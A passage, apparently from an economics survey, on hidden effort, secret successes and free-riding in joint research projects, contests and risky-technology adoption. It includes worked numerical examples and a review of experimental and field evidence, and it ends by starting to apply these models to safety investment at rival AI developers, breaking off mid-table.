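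The hidden contest raises the chance of a proof by 4.7 percentage points, but it also raises the two contestants' expected total work from 1.22 to 1.81 person-years, partly because one may continue after the other has succeeded. The extra work costs them about $12,000. A foundation that counted their costs as its own would therefore choose the hidden contest only if a proof was worth more than about $254,000 to it, though it could offer at most $100,000 as a prize. It would also have to wait until the deadline to publish the proof. Halac and colleagues leave discounting out of their main model but note that it would favor the public contest.

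The sponsor must also be able to keep successes secret. Netflix could have done this because it tested the contestants' algorithms on data that only it had. A successful contestant might want to tell the others to discourage them and keep more of the prize. But if λ*w*/*N* is at least *c*, the news would make them work more, so the contestant does better to keep quiet.

### An employer with a team and two milestones

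A sponsor who can change the size of the prize has less use for secrecy. Moroni studies an employer who can promise any bonus to whoever succeeds, as long as workers never have to pay the employer. For a project with one milestone, under the best contract the employer announces a success immediately. Hiding it would let the employer offer smaller bonuses, but workers would do some unnecessary work. Halac and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their sponsor has a fixed prize and cannot raise it as contestants lose hope.

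In Moroni's model, an employer has to pay workers more than their effort costs, or they will put off working. Suppose the employer hires two mathematicians, with the usual costs and chances, to work full time for six months. A bonus that just covers the expected cost of effort would start at $33,300 and rise to $56,200 as their belief falls. By Moroni's formula, the first-day bonus has to be about $41,800 to keep them from waiting for the later, larger ones.

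A colleague makes this cheaper for the employer, because a worker who waits may lose the bonus to the colleague. One mathematician doing the same total amount of work alone over a year would need a first-day bonus of about $55,000. The employer in a one-stage project therefore benefits from competition, while the two authors slow down when another member joins because they share the benefit of a success.

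The employer stops early because a later end date raises the bonus for every success before it. If the pair continued until their belief fell to 0.2, the final bonus would have to be $100,000 and the first-day bonus about $51,700.

With two milestones, workers are also tempted to let a colleague complete the first, because each expects second-stage pay that more than makes up for their effort in that stage, no matter who completes the first. To prevent this, the employer has to offer each worker in the first stage at least what they could expect to get by idling, on top of the extra pay that a one-stage project requires.

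The employer can reduce this cost by making the second stage less attractive to workers who did not complete the first, for example by giving them less time to work on it. The worker who did complete it gets a longer deadline, less competition and larger bonuses for further success. Moroni finds that the employer prefers such rewards to cash. Because the second stage is inefficiently short, giving the successful worker more time creates value, while a cash bonus only transfers money.

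The employer can also benefit from leaving some workers out of the first stage. These workers join after the project passes its first milestone, so they have no chance to free-ride on the earlier work. This is most useful when free-riding is expensive to prevent and the project is not very valuable. Identical workers may thus get different jobs from the start, and their careers may diverge further after one success, even though the employer has learned nothing about their abilities.

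### Unequal pay instead of a deadline

A team without an employer can also benefit from treating its members differently. In *Procrastination in Teams, Contract Design and Discrimination*, Weinschenk (2011) finds that members who share the reward equally start working only shortly before the time limit. The best contract the team can write pays them unequally. Such contracts are central to Weinschenk's later finding that a team with the best contracts does not need a deadline.

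Unequal pay can replace a deadline, as a similar calculation for the two authors shows. Suppose a proof brings them $200,000 in prize money to divide as they like. If they share it equally, they can expect a combined payoff of about $68,000, or $69,000 with the best deadline. If one author gets all the money, that author has nobody to wait for and works full time until the belief falls to 0.1, the point at which a coordinated pair would stop. The other does nothing. A deadline wouldn't help here, because it could only cut off useful work. The expected combined payoff is $74,200, close to the $76,600 they would get by coordinating fully.

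The author who gets the prize could pay the other $37,000 in advance, which would leave both better off than under equal sharing. Without such a payment, they would have to agree on who gets the money. However, Weinschenk finds that members with higher wages can end up worse off than those with lower wages. This is possible because wages do not measure how much effort someone has to make.

### Choosing a design

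A project's designer has to decide when to release news of a success and how to divide the reward. The best choices depend mainly on whether a second success is useful, whether the project may be impossible, and whether the reward is fixed.

| Project | When to announce a success | How to reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible, and a second success adds value | Let partners decide, with a deadline short enough to keep them working full time | Equal benefit to both |
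| Feasible, one success is enough, fixed prize | At once | Everything to the first to succeed |
| Possibly infeasible, one success is enough, fixed prize that is large compared with the cost of work | At the end | Equal shares for all who succeed |
| Possibly infeasible, one success is enough, adjustable bonuses | At once | A bonus for the first to succeed, which can rise as hope fades |
| Uncertain first stage followed by a slow second stage | After a silent period | A prize for each stage |

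The third and fourth rows differ only in the sponsor's budget. A foundation that has already promised its whole budget should consider secrecy, while a firm that can raise its bonuses should not. The foundation would need a rough estimate of the success rate to check whether a shared prize is still worth working for. If it overestimates that rate, contestants who expect to share the prize may give up sooner than they would in an ordinary race.

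A designer also needs to control who hears of a success and how it is rewarded, and may be able to control neither. A mathematician with a proof can post it online the same day, and no contract can transfer the satisfaction of having the theorem settled. The foundation can add prize money to what the two mathematicians already gain from a proof, but it cannot stop either of them from benefiting when the other succeeds.

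## Following private beliefs when the only public news is failure

In the theorem project, each author correctly predicts how much the other works, so the two always hold the same belief. When the only public news is failure, participants' beliefs can differ. In Bonatti and Hörner's 2017 model, firms that have all seen the same failure-free history can disagree sharply about whether a technology is dangerous.

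### A process that may be dangerous

Suppose two chemical companies have adopted the same new process, which is either safe or dangerous for both. Each can take precautions that cost $1 million a year and prevent all accidents, or protect only part of its production. Without precautions, a dangerous process causes an accident once a year on average, which costs the company that has it $5 million. A safe process never causes one. Everyone hears of an accident, but neither company can see whether the other is taking precautions.

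Bonatti and Hörner call taking precautions "the safe action" and interpret it as effort that reduces risk. Their model also covers a firm that keeps using an older technology whose costs it knows.

The companies share neither rewards nor losses, so an accident at one does not harm the other. It helps the other company by proving that the process is dangerous, and both companies take precautions from then on.

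Let *q*, the danger belief, be the probability a company gives to the process being dangerous. It starts at 0.5, and the companies discount the future at 10% a year. While no accident happens, *q* falls as the belief *p* in the paper does, at a rate that depends on the amount of unprotected production, but here a year without an accident is good news.

If a company believes the probability that the process is dangerous is 0.5, running it without precautions costs an expected $2.5 million a year in accidents and saves only $1 million. The company may still want to do so, because it cannot learn whether the process is safe while taking precautions, and if the process is safe, it can save $1 million every year from then on.

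To see when a company should drop its precautions, consider doing so one day earlier. If the process is safe, the company saves a day's precautions. If it is dangerous, the company loses money that day at a net rate of $4 million a year, but the day may also bring an accident that serves as a warning. The warning saves $4 million a year until the time when the next accident would have happened anyway. Let *D* be the expected length of that time in years, after discounting. Dropping precautions earlier is worthwhile if

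(1 − q) × 1 > q × 4 × (1 − D).

For a company on its own, *D* is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and the condition holds whenever *q* is below 0.73. If the other company is already running without precautions, an accident there would soon give a warning anyway, so *D* is only 1/2.1, or 0.48, and the company should keep its precautions until *q* falls to 0.32. If two companies coordinate, an accident at either warns both, so 2*D* replaces *D* and they should drop precautions together whenever *q* is below 0.84.

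When *q* is below 0.32, both companies drop their precautions at once, as a coordinated pair would. When *q* is above 0.73, neither company ever drops them, so they learn nothing. Hidden action causes a different problem when *q* is between these levels.

### Why the companies cannot settle on a plan

The two authors found an equilibrium by working part time, at a pace that left each indifferent between working now and later.

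The companies cannot do the same by protecting part of their production. As long as *q* is above 0.2, an unprotected hour costs more in expected accidents than it saves in precautions. A company that will have a given number of unprotected hours would rather have them later, because it prefers to pay later and because an accident at the other company might make them unnecessary. Bonatti and Hörner prove that a company's best reply is always to take full precautions until some date and none after that, unless an accident happens.

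Any part-time plan would also be unstable. Suppose the plan is for each company to protect half of its production, and one secretly protects all of it for a month. It learns less from a quiet month than it would have under the plan, so it stays more worried and has more reason to keep up its precautions. If it had protected nothing instead, a quiet month would have made it more confident and more inclined to continue without precautions. Either way, a small departure from the plan leads to a larger one. In the theorem project, departures correct themselves, because an author who secretly slacks stays more hopeful and returns to work.

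This leaves plans in which each company drops its precautions on a fixed date, but these fail too, because whatever the two dates are, at least one company would rather change its own. If one company drops its precautions immediately, the other does best to watch for 0.74 years, by which time *q* will have fallen to 0.32 if no accident has happened. But then the first would rather watch the second, and drop its own precautions after 1.48 years. The second would then prefer 2.22 years, and the first 2.96. A company that expects the other to take more than about 2.7 years would rather drop its precautions immediately than wait, so the second does that, and the cycle starts again.

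### Choosing the date at random

In equilibrium, each company therefore chooses its date at random. This can describe real companies even if they don't deliberately randomize, as long as neither can predict the other's date. Bonatti and Hörner show that the game with two firms has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the theorem project has many equilibria.

The distribution of dates for this example takes only a few steps to work out. Let *x* be the danger odds, q/(1 − q), as seen by a company that is still taking precautions. Since the company must be indifferent between dropping them now and a little later, the condition above must hold with equality, which gives

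D = 1 − 1/(4x).

Let *m* be the rate at which this company expects accidents at the other one if the process is dangerous. It is less than 1 because the other may still be taking precautions. While no accident happens, the odds fall according to dx/dt = −mx. As *D* is a discounted waiting time, it changes according to

dD/dt = (1.1 + m)D − 1.

The indifference condition also implies dD/dt = −m(1 − D). Setting the two equal gives m = 1 − 1.1D, and putting this into the equation for the odds gives

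dx/dt = 0.1x − 0.275, so x = 2.75 − 1.75e^(0.1t).

The odds start at 1, so *x* is also the chance that the other company has had no accident by time *t* if the process is dangerous. This chance falls only when the other has dropped its precautions, so its rate of decline reveals how likely that is. The probability that a company is still taking precautions at time *t* must be

x + dx/dt = 2.75 − 1.925e^(0.1t).

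At the start, each company drops its precautions immediately with a probability of 17.5% and keeps taking them with a probability of 82.5%. The odds reach the level that corresponds to *q* = 0.32 after 2.61 years. By then, the probability that a company is still taking precautions has fallen to 25%, and any company still taking them stops at that moment.

| Years without an accident | Chance that a company has dropped precautions | *q* if it is still taking them | *q* if it dropped them at the start |
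|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2.61 | 75%, then 100% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

After 2.61 years without an accident, a company that took precautions may think there is a 32% chance that the process is dangerous, while one that dropped its precautions at the start puts the chance at 3%. Both started with the same belief, saw the same public news and reasoned correctly. But the careful company can't tell whether there was no accident because the process is safe or because the other company was careful too. The company that dropped its precautions has stronger evidence that the process is safe, because it knows there was no accident even without them.

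Once both companies are running without precautions, each knows that the other is doing so, but not when it began. Both grow more confident at the same pace, so the company that waited still puts the odds of danger about 14 times as high as the other does, however long they run.

The result still holds if precautions don't prevent every accident. If a dangerous plant can have accidents even when it takes precautions, the companies learn a little while being careful, and Bonatti and Hörner again find an equilibrium with random dates. Companies that start out too worried to drop their precautions will then eventually drop them if there are no accidents.

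They could not fully solve the case in which an accident is a sign of danger but not proof, which is more realistic for many technologies. They expect more disagreement in that case. After a first accident, a company with a long clean record of its own might carry on, while one that had always been careful would not.

### More companies, slower learning

In equilibrium, each company's costs are equivalent to paying $650,000 a year forever. This figure can be calculated from the case of a company that drops its precautions at the start. Since *x* is 1 at that point, the company is indifferent only if *D* is 0.75. If the process is safe, the company pays nothing. If it is dangerous, its costs are equivalent to $1.3 million a year, which is $1 million plus 10% of $3 million (4 × $0.75 million). The average of the two cases is $650,000 a year.

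Each company pays $650,000 whether there are two companies or fifty, because the number of companies does not appear in this calculation. With five companies, each would drop its precautions at the start with a probability of only 4.4%, and would wait until the last possible date, now 3.32 years away, with a probability of 60%. A company's four rivals together would then be as likely to have an early accident as its single rival was in the two-company case.

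Learning is slower with more companies, at least at first. If the process is dangerous, the average time to the first accident is one year with one company, 1.64 years with two, and 2.1 years with five. A larger team also delayed the proof of the theorem, but there each member at least benefited from sharing the work with more people.

### What changes when precautions are visible

Both companies would be better off if they could see each other's precautions. In the authors' model of joint projects, visible effort made the partners worse off because of the discouragement effect. Here, when one company openly runs without precautions and has no accident, the other becomes more confident and drops some of its own precautions, so both learn faster.

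*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyzes the game with visible actions. Its example is aircraft makers switching to lithium-ion batteries, which are lighter than nickel–cadmium ones but may be more dangerous. When people suspected the new batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

In the symmetric equilibrium, both chemical companies can leave part of their production unprotected. If one departs from the plan, both companies' beliefs change, so the two never disagree. By the model's formulas, each company would start by leaving 26% of its production unprotected and would drop all precautions after about ten months without an accident. The two would begin when they put the probability of danger below 0.76, while a company on its own would begin only below 0.73. This is the encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris described,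 which was absent among the oil companies. One accident settles the question, as one discovery did for the oil companies, but a month without an accident does not, and a company can use such a month to encourage the other to take part.

| | Yearly cost to each of two | Yearly cost to each of five | Average years to first accident with two, if the process is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden precautions | $650,000 | $650,000 | 1.64 |
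| Visible precautions, shared equally | $613,000 | $592,000 | 0.85 |
| Coordinated benchmark | $595,000 | $539,000 | 0.50 |

A company on its own would pay $682,000. The presence of a second company therefore saves it $32,000 a year if precautions are hidden and $69,000 if they are visible.

These figures include only the companies' own costs, and people who live near the plants might rank the arrangements in the opposite order. If the process is dangerous, every row of the table includes exactly one accident, because all the companies eventually drop their precautions and resume them after the first accident. Better coordination only makes that accident happen sooner. Bonatti and Hörner note that their model also fits activities society would rather discourage, such as tax evasion, where evading is private but getting caught is usually public. Only the evaders would want faster learning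 in that case.

Keller and Rady found two further results that do not hold when the public news is success. One is that free information can raise the companies' costs. Suppose the two companies with visible precautions are offered a free but weak test that will move their belief from 0.50 to either 0.45 or 0.55. The test would raise each company's expected cost by about $1,000 a year because of how the other would respond to the result. A test that settled the question would lower the expected cost to $500,000.

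The other result is that the player who goes first does better in the most unequal arrangement the paper constructs for two players. That player takes the risk while the danger belief is still high, and the other takes over once the belief has fallen. The second player can't free-ride, because by the time it benefits from what the first has learned, it has to take the risk itself while the first watches.

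### Advice, insurance and subsidies

Even if precautions stay hidden, someone both companies trust could privately advise each of them on when to drop its precautions. The companies lose money by dropping them on different dates. If one does so at the start and the other after 2.61 years, their costs average $649,000. If both do so at the start or both wait 2.61 years, the average over those two cases is $642,000.

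A mediator can therefore help by making the dates a little more likely to be close together. Bonatti and Hörner suggest a trade association could do this. The mediator has to advise each company privately, because a company that knew the other's date would want to choose a different one. Bonatti and Hörner show that a small amount of such coordination always lowers costs and that the companies would follow the advice. They could not work out the best scheme, so it is unclear how much of the loss a mediator could recover.

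In the 2015 version of the paper, Bonatti and Hörner show that the companies reach the coordinated benchmark if they agree to insure each other by sharing losses in the right proportion, whether or not they can see each other's precautions.

In the example, an accident costs $5 million, and the right payment to the company that has it is about $1.9 million. If the process is dangerous and both companies are running without precautions, each has expected costs equivalent to $1.19 million a year. After an accident at one, the other takes precautions, which cost $1 million a year. The warning therefore saves it $190,000 a year, or $1.9 million in total at a discount rate of 10%. If it has to pay that amount to the company that had the accident, it gains nothing by waiting for the other company to have one. Each company then faces the same choice as a company on its own whose accidents cost $3.1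 million, and drops its precautions immediately if it puts the probability that the process is dangerous below 0.84.

The insurance here is meant to make the companies less careful, because they take more care than is good for them as a group. People usually worry about this effect of insurance, and it could do harm here too if accidents also hurt outsiders.

A subsidy for running without precautions would also make the companies act sooner, but it would not bring the dates on which they act closer together. The companies would need to agree on the insurance before an accident happens and verify what it cost. The scheme's main attraction is that they would not need to verify anyone's precautions.

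### Partners who keep bad news to themselves

The chemical companies disagree because they have behaved differently, but partners can also come to disagree because one of them has learned something privately. Guo and Roesler study two partners on a joint project, each of whom may privately discover that its prospects are poor. For example, a consultant adapting new software to a client's needs may find that it is incompatible with the client's other systems. The project could still succeed, but the consultant's work on it is no longer worth the effort.

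A consultant who knows of the problem can leave and do something else, or stay and hope that the partner, who doesn't know of it, will get the software working. Leaving would reveal the problem, and the partner would then leave too. So the consultant stays for a while without working.

In one of the paper's examples, a good project takes one person a year of full-time work on average, a bad one takes two, and partners are very impatient. By the paper's formulas, a partner who has found no problem starts at 24% of full time and slows to 17% over the next 3.2 years. Nobody leaves during that time, so a partner learns nothing from seeing that the other is still there. If the project is bad, there is by then a one-in-three chance that the other partner has found out and stopped working. By that point, staying is also no longer clearly better than leaving.

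From that point, partners who know of the problem leave at random times, after another 3.3 years on average if nothing else ends the project first. If they all left at once, anyone still there would clearly have found no problem. The remaining partners would then become more hopeful and work harder, so a partner who knew of the problem would have done better to stay. A partner who stays now provides some reassurance, but there is also more to learn by waiting to see whether the other leaves, so effort drops to 15%.

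In that example, finding no problem reassures partners just enough to offset the lack of success. In the more general case it does not, and even partners who have found no problem gradually lose hope. As they work less, staying becomes less attractive to partners who know of the problem, and eventually anyone who discovers it leaves immediately. This also explains Guo and Roesler's finding that better outside opportunities can help a partnership, since a partner who has them leaves sooner after learning of the problem.

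Rivals keep quiet for a different reason. Guo and Roesler contrast the partners in their model with the competing firms in Akcigit and Liu (2015), which never reveal that a line of research is a dead end because they gain if a competitor wastes time on it. Leaving can be informative among competitors too. In *Exit Dilemma*, Cetemen and Margaria (2024) study two firms in a shrinking market. Each firm judges the market's condition from its own customers but can see if the other leaves. The larger firm is better informed because it is more likely to have customers, but either firm may leave first, depending on the circumstances.

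### When actions are visible but results are not

In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), two players take turns deciding whether to try a risky option. Each sees the other's choices but not their results, the reverse of a project with hidden effort and public news. As with the oil companies, the news is of success rather than failure, and players do not share their winnings.

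Suppose two companies take turns deciding whether to drill at a site that has a 30% chance of being good. Drilling costs $1 million each time. At a good site, each attempt has an 80% chance of success, and a success brings in $2.5 million. The companies discount payoffs by 10% per round.

Both companies start with a 30% belief that the site is good. If results are public and the first company fails, that belief falls to 8%. A company acting on its own would stop at 11%, so nobody drills again. A coordinated pair would stop only at 6%, so it would try once more. If results are private, the second company sees the first one drill but doesn't learn that it failed. Its belief stays at 30%, so it drills too, making the second attempt that a coordinated pair would have made.

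A company may also drill again after a failure to look successful. A company that has struck oil keeps drilling, so a second attempt can persuade the other company that the site is good and lead it to drill as well. In this example, a company would drill again for this reason only if, after the failure, it still believed the chance that the site is good was above 9.5%. Its belief is 8%, so it stops, though it would continue at a slightly more promising site.

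Renault and colleagues prove that players always experiment at least as much when results are private as when they are public. If the site is bad and players do not randomize, the total number of attempts is never more than one below the coordinated number, and always less than twice that number. These bounds do not cover equilibria in which players assume that anyone who stops has succeeded, or the cases that have no equilibrium without randomization.

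The model also requires the players to move at set intervals. If they could switch between options instantly, they could use quick switches as a code to tell each other their results while losing almost nothing.

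## Checking the predictions against experiments and field data

Researchers can check several predictions of the theory of joint projects. Members should work less as time passes without a success, and larger teams should take longer to succeed. A nearby deadline should make members work earlier. If success is the only public news, members should do no worse when they cannot see each other's effort than when they can, at least if they respond only to their beliefs about the project.

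A decline in effort does not show that partners are free-riding, because a lone author or a coordinated pair also stops after enough failures. More informative tests are whether people work less when they expect their partners to work more, and how they respond when they can see each other's effort.

### Partners who can and cannot see each other's effort

Brütt ran the experiment that comes closest to Bonatti and Hörner's model, with 384 students who took part online in Amsterdam in 2020. In the treatments with joint projects, two students worked on a project with a 50% chance of being feasible. They had two stages to complete it, and a success in either stage paid each of them €13. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100% in each stage, and the chance that a feasible project succeeded in that stage was the average of the two efforts. Full effort cost €2 and half effort cost 50 cents.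 In some sessions, students saw their partner's first-stage effort before choosing their own for the second stage.

| | First stage, predicted | First stage, observed | Second stage, predicted | Second stage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Visible effort | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |

In equilibrium, effort is higher in the second stage because there is no later work by the partner to wait for. With hidden effort, the students chose about as much work over the two stages as the theory predicts, but they put almost two-thirds of it into the first stage instead of a third. Their effort fell after a failure, as the two authors' did, but in this game the theory predicts a rise. They did hold back a little in the first stage, since a student who ignored the second stage entirely would have chosen 81%.

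Seeing each other's effort was predicted to lower first-stage effort by 24 percentage points, but effort was about 10 points higher. The evidence against a large fall is much stronger than the evidence for a rise, which is borderline for joint projects alone (p = 0.058) and somewhat stronger when Brütt includes students who worked on separate projects (p = 0.029).

The students seem to have understood the discouragement effect. When a partner's visible effort was one percentage point higher and the project still failed, they rated its chance of being feasible 0.16 points lower on average. They expected their partners to react similarly, and those who were more pessimistic worked less in the second stage. But the students did not reduce their first-stage effort to keep their partners hopeful.

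Brütt looked for signs that students rewarded hard-working partners or punished idle ones within a round, and found none. Brütt suggests instead that students led by example and that visible effort helped groups settle on a norm of working hard. Effort varied less within groups when it was visible, and students who had seen high effort in earlier rounds tended to work harder later, though the evidence for this is again borderline.

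A norm of this kind had time to develop, because each student played 30 rounds with partners drawn from the same group of six and so met each of the others about six times. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the members complete one project and never meet again. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt the prediction for colleagues who work together regularly than for strangers on a single project.

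The teams' payoffs do not support Brütt's conclusion that they largely overcame free-riding. Brütt takes full effort in the first stage as the efficient plan, which would earn each student an average of €4.50 after costs. Under the rules of the game, each student would earn slightly more, €4.63, if the pair put in 25% effort in the first stage and full effort in the second. Both plans complete every feasible project, but under the second plan an early success sometimes saves the pair most of the cost. At the average efforts in the experiment, a student would earn about €3.92 when effort is hidden, slightly less than the €4.07 in equilibrium. When effort is visible, a student would earn €4.02, compared with €4.01 in equilibrium.

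The students therefore worked earlier than predicted but gained nothing by it. The game has no discounting, and because costs rise with the square of effort, leaving work for later can be worthwhile. A game in which delay substantially reduced earnings would better test whether partners can avoid harmful procrastination.

### Whether people wait for their partners

The two authors work slowly because each expects the other to do some of the work. Crosetto, Gaudeul and Riener (2012), in *Partnerships, Imperfect Monitoring and Outside Options*, tested for this kind of response in Jena. In each period, two people decide whether to join a common project or work on private ones. Each sees which project the other chose but not how much effort the other makes. Both know how the chance of success depends on effort, so they know whether the project is feasible.

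In this game, a self-interested member who expects one more unit of effort from the partner should contribute one unit less. But the subjects did not adjust their effort when their beliefs about their partner changed. People who behave this way would not produce the slow equilibrium of the theorem project.

The Jena subjects also left the common project too often, even when they expected their partner to contribute enough to make staying worthwhile. Better private projects led to more breakups but didn't make people work harder on the common project. In Guo and Roesler's model, better outside options help partly because partners who have learned bad news leave sooner, but the Jena subjects had no bad news to learn.

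In *Do Teams Procrastinate?*, Goerg, Kube and colleagues (2016) studied waiting more directly. Pairs of people worked on a joint project for a fixed number of periods and earned money only if it succeeded. In some treatments, the experimenters decided in advance that one member would work either in every period or only shortly before the deadline. Some of the effort patterns looked like strategic procrastination. After comparing the treatments, Goerg and colleagues attributed these patterns to people's concern for how their partner fared, not to a calculation that the partner's work might make theirs unnecessary.

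Other evidence suggests that people do shirk when they share what they produce. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti (2015), in *Peer Pressure and Moral Hazard in Teams*, found widespread free-riding in a virtual workplace, as Holmstrom's theory predicts. A weak form of peer monitoring overcame it, and workers then performed as well as people who received individual incentives, even though they were anonymous and could not threaten one another.

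This does not contradict the discouragement effect, which arises only when people are unsure whether the project is feasible. But Bonatti and Hörner's model does not explain why monitoring helped so much. Together with Brütt's results, the large benefit from monitoring suggests that people dislike being seen to do less than their share, a motive the model leaves out.

### Letting others take the risk

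Experiments in which players share information but not a prize have found more free-riding. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people in Sydney play a version of Keller and colleagues' game in groups of two or three. Every second, each player chose between a safe option that paid 10 points and a risky one that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good risky option paid 2,500 points every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one never paid. The players could see one another's choices and winnings.

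In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so players could learn from one another. In the other groups, each player's risky option was good or bad independently of the others', so players had nothing to learn from one another.

| | Pairs, same option | Pairs, independent options | Threes, same option | Threes, independent options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
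| Share of time each player explores | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where free-riding should occur | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Share of time when exactly one player explores | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Share of cases in which a player switches only once, from risky to safe, or never | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |

Players who learn from one another also lose hope sooner, so the first row alone would not establish free-riding. The second row accounts for this by comparing players with similar beliefs, just above the level at which a lone player should stop. At those beliefs, players often left the exploring to someone else, and they switched back and forth instead of stopping together. Players who could learn from others also earned about 20% more in pairs and 45% more in groups of three.

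However, players with a common option also explored less at optimistic beliefs, where they had no reason to free-ride. In pairs, the gap was larger at beliefs where free-riding benefits a player, which suggests some strategic thinking. Hoelzemann and Klein found no such difference in groups of three.

Players explored less as failures accumulated, as the theory predicts, but they did not stop when they should have. Beliefs fell below the lone-worker threshold for long enough to measure in both pairs and groups of three in only one game. In that game, players with independent options still explored 66% of the time in pairs and 76% of the time in threes. Brütt cites an experiment by Kwon (2020) in which groups also continued at more pessimistic beliefs than predicted. Other experiments have found that people on their own explore too little, so there may be no consistent bias.

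Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, used a simpler game with two players and two periods. One player gives up less by trying the risky option, so the prediction is that this player tries it first while the other waits. In an earlier version of the study, *Be My Guinea Pig* (2009), they report that when only one player took the risk in the first period, it was the predicted one at least 96% of the time. But players tried the risky option too rarely overall. This shortfall is harder to interpret because, as Hoelzemann and Klein point out, the experimenters did not tell players how likely the risky option was to be good.

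These results make it plausible that people free-ride when they can do so by watching others. Watching others is much simpler than forecasting how hard an unseen partner will work over several months.

The Sydney experiment also gives some evidence on group size. At the beliefs where free-riding should occur, each player explored about half the time in both pairs and threes, so a group of three explored about 50% more in total than a pair. In the theorem project, by contrast, total effort at a given belief falls as the team grows. The comparison is indirect because the Sydney players shared no prize and could see one another's choices. Chadi and Homolka note in *Under (peer) pressure* that there is little causal evidence on team size in general, so the prediction that larger teams are slower remains largely untested.

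### Drilling before a lease expires

The clearest field evidence that deadlines change behaviour comes from natural gas drilling. *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development* (Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis, 2024) studies the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana, where a company that leases mineral rights usually has three years to drill a producing well or lose the lease. One well keeps the lease for as long as it produces.

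The data cover 38,694 leases in 1,226 drilling units of about a square mile each. The chance that a company would start the first well in a unit rose sharply just before the first lease expired. Some leases let the company pay for a two-year extension. In units where the first lease to expire had this option, the spike at the original deadline was smaller, and a larger one followed two years later. The two authors likewise delay their work if they expect the foundation to extend their deadline.

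But this rush does not show that companies were waiting for one another. A single operator decides when to drill in each unit, and the leaseholders share both the costs and the revenue. The rush also occurred whether or not the operator controlled nearby units. If companies had mainly been waiting to learn from their neighbours' wells, those that controlled the nearby units should have behaved differently.

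Herrnstadt and colleagues give another explanation for drilling just before a deadline. A company that drills one well keeps the right to drill more when prices improve. Of the units with any drilling, 74% had only one well, and the model's estimates imply that companies expected to lose money on some of the wells they drilled just before a deadline.

The deadlines can still be useful because landowners take a royalty, typically 20% to 25% of revenue. The company pays the drilling costs but keeps only part of the revenue, so it drills later than would be best for both parties together. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that a deadline recovers 7.3% of the joint value lost through a 25% royalty. For a conventional gas field with room for only one well per lease, they estimate that it recovers 42.6%. As in the theorem project, a deadline can change the timing of work considerably while adding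 little to the parties' joint payoff.

Offshore drilling provides better evidence that companies wait for their neighbours' results. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, examined leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1980. Little exploration had taken place in these areas, so a company could learn a lot from a neighbour's well. For each year of a lease, they estimated the chance that exploration would begin and related it to what drilling had found. Models in which each company acts in its own interest described the timing better than models in which the companies coordinate.

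This supports Keller and colleagues' account of free-riding on information. It does not test what happens in a team, because a company that finds oil on its own tract does not share the oil with its neighbours.

Companies that use hydraulic fracturing can also learn from experience. Covert (2015) studied how they learn which mix of water and other inputs produces the most from a well at a given location. But they are learning how best to carry out a project, whereas the two authors are trying to find out whether their project can succeed at all.

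### Farmers and their neighbours

Farmers who try a new seed also produce information for their neighbours. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) studied the adoption of high-yielding seeds in India during the Green Revolution. According to Dong's *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (2016), they found that farmers did not fully account for how much the rest of the village would learn from their trials. This is the same shortfall as in the game with oil companies.

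Dong also describes studies that compare farmers with different amounts of experience. Conley and Udry (2010) found that novice farmers in Ghana responded much more than experienced farmers to news about fertiliser from people they knew. Bandiera and Rasul (2006) found that experienced farmers in northern Mozambique were more likely to adopt a new crop and paid less attention to what others chose.

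A farmer who continues with the same seed after a neighbour's crop does badly may still have learned from the neighbour. If the neighbour is an expert and plants the seed again, that suggests the seed is still promising. Dong argues that studies which overlook this can underestimate how much farmers learn from one another. Partners cannot send such signals when their effort is hidden.

### How close the tests come to the full model

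Most of these studies lack at least one of the three main features of Bonatti and Hörner's 2011 model.

| Study | Effort hidden from the others | Project may be infeasible | Members share the benefit of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brütt, joint projects | In half the treatments | Yes | Yes |
| Crosetto and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corgnet and colleagues | Only without monitoring | No | Yes |
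| Hoelzemann and Klein | No | Yes | No |
| Boyce and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Hendricks and Porter | No | Yes | No |
| Herrnstadt and colleagues | No, one operator decides | Partly, output is uncertain | Yes, but they share the costs too |
| Foster and Rosenzweig | No | Partly, yields are uncertain | No |

Only Brütt's experiment combines all three, but it has just two stages and two members, so it cannot show whether effort declines gradually, whether a larger team is slower, or how far a deadline brings work forward. None of these studies tests the full model. All of them concern news of success or ordinary results, so they also do not test the 2017 prediction that companies using a dangerous technology will come to hold very different beliefs about it.

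Experimenters could come closer by changing the Sydney game. They could hide the players' choices, pay everyone for the first success and then end the game, while varying the group size and the time limit. They could also have each group play together only once, so that nobody could build a reputation for hard work.

Field tests are harder because researchers usually cannot see effort that partners hide from each other. Drilling records are useful because a well is hard to hide, but for the same reason they cannot show how companies behave when their effort is secret. To study that, a researcher would need private records of each member's work, such as time sheets the other members never see.

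## Judging which model fits safety work at rival AI developers

AI developers spend money, staff time and delay on reducing the risks from their systems, and their rivals can rarely see how much. This looks like the hidden effort of the two mathematicians or the chemical companies, but neither of Bonatti and Hörner's models is about AI, so applying them here is an inference. How well they fit depends on the answers to four questions:

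- Does one developer's success benefit the others?
- Does the developer publish it?
- Does everyone hear of a failure?
- Who bears the harm?

The answers differ from one kind of safety work to another. Three kinds correspond to models that economists and others have already solved.

| | A safety technique for general use | A system whose dangers show only in incidents | A race in which safety costs speed |
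|---|---|---|---|
| Does a success benefit the others? | Yes, fully | Only through what they learn | Less than winning would |
| Does the developer publish it? | Yes, at once | There is no success to publish | Rivals may or may not know one another's abilities |
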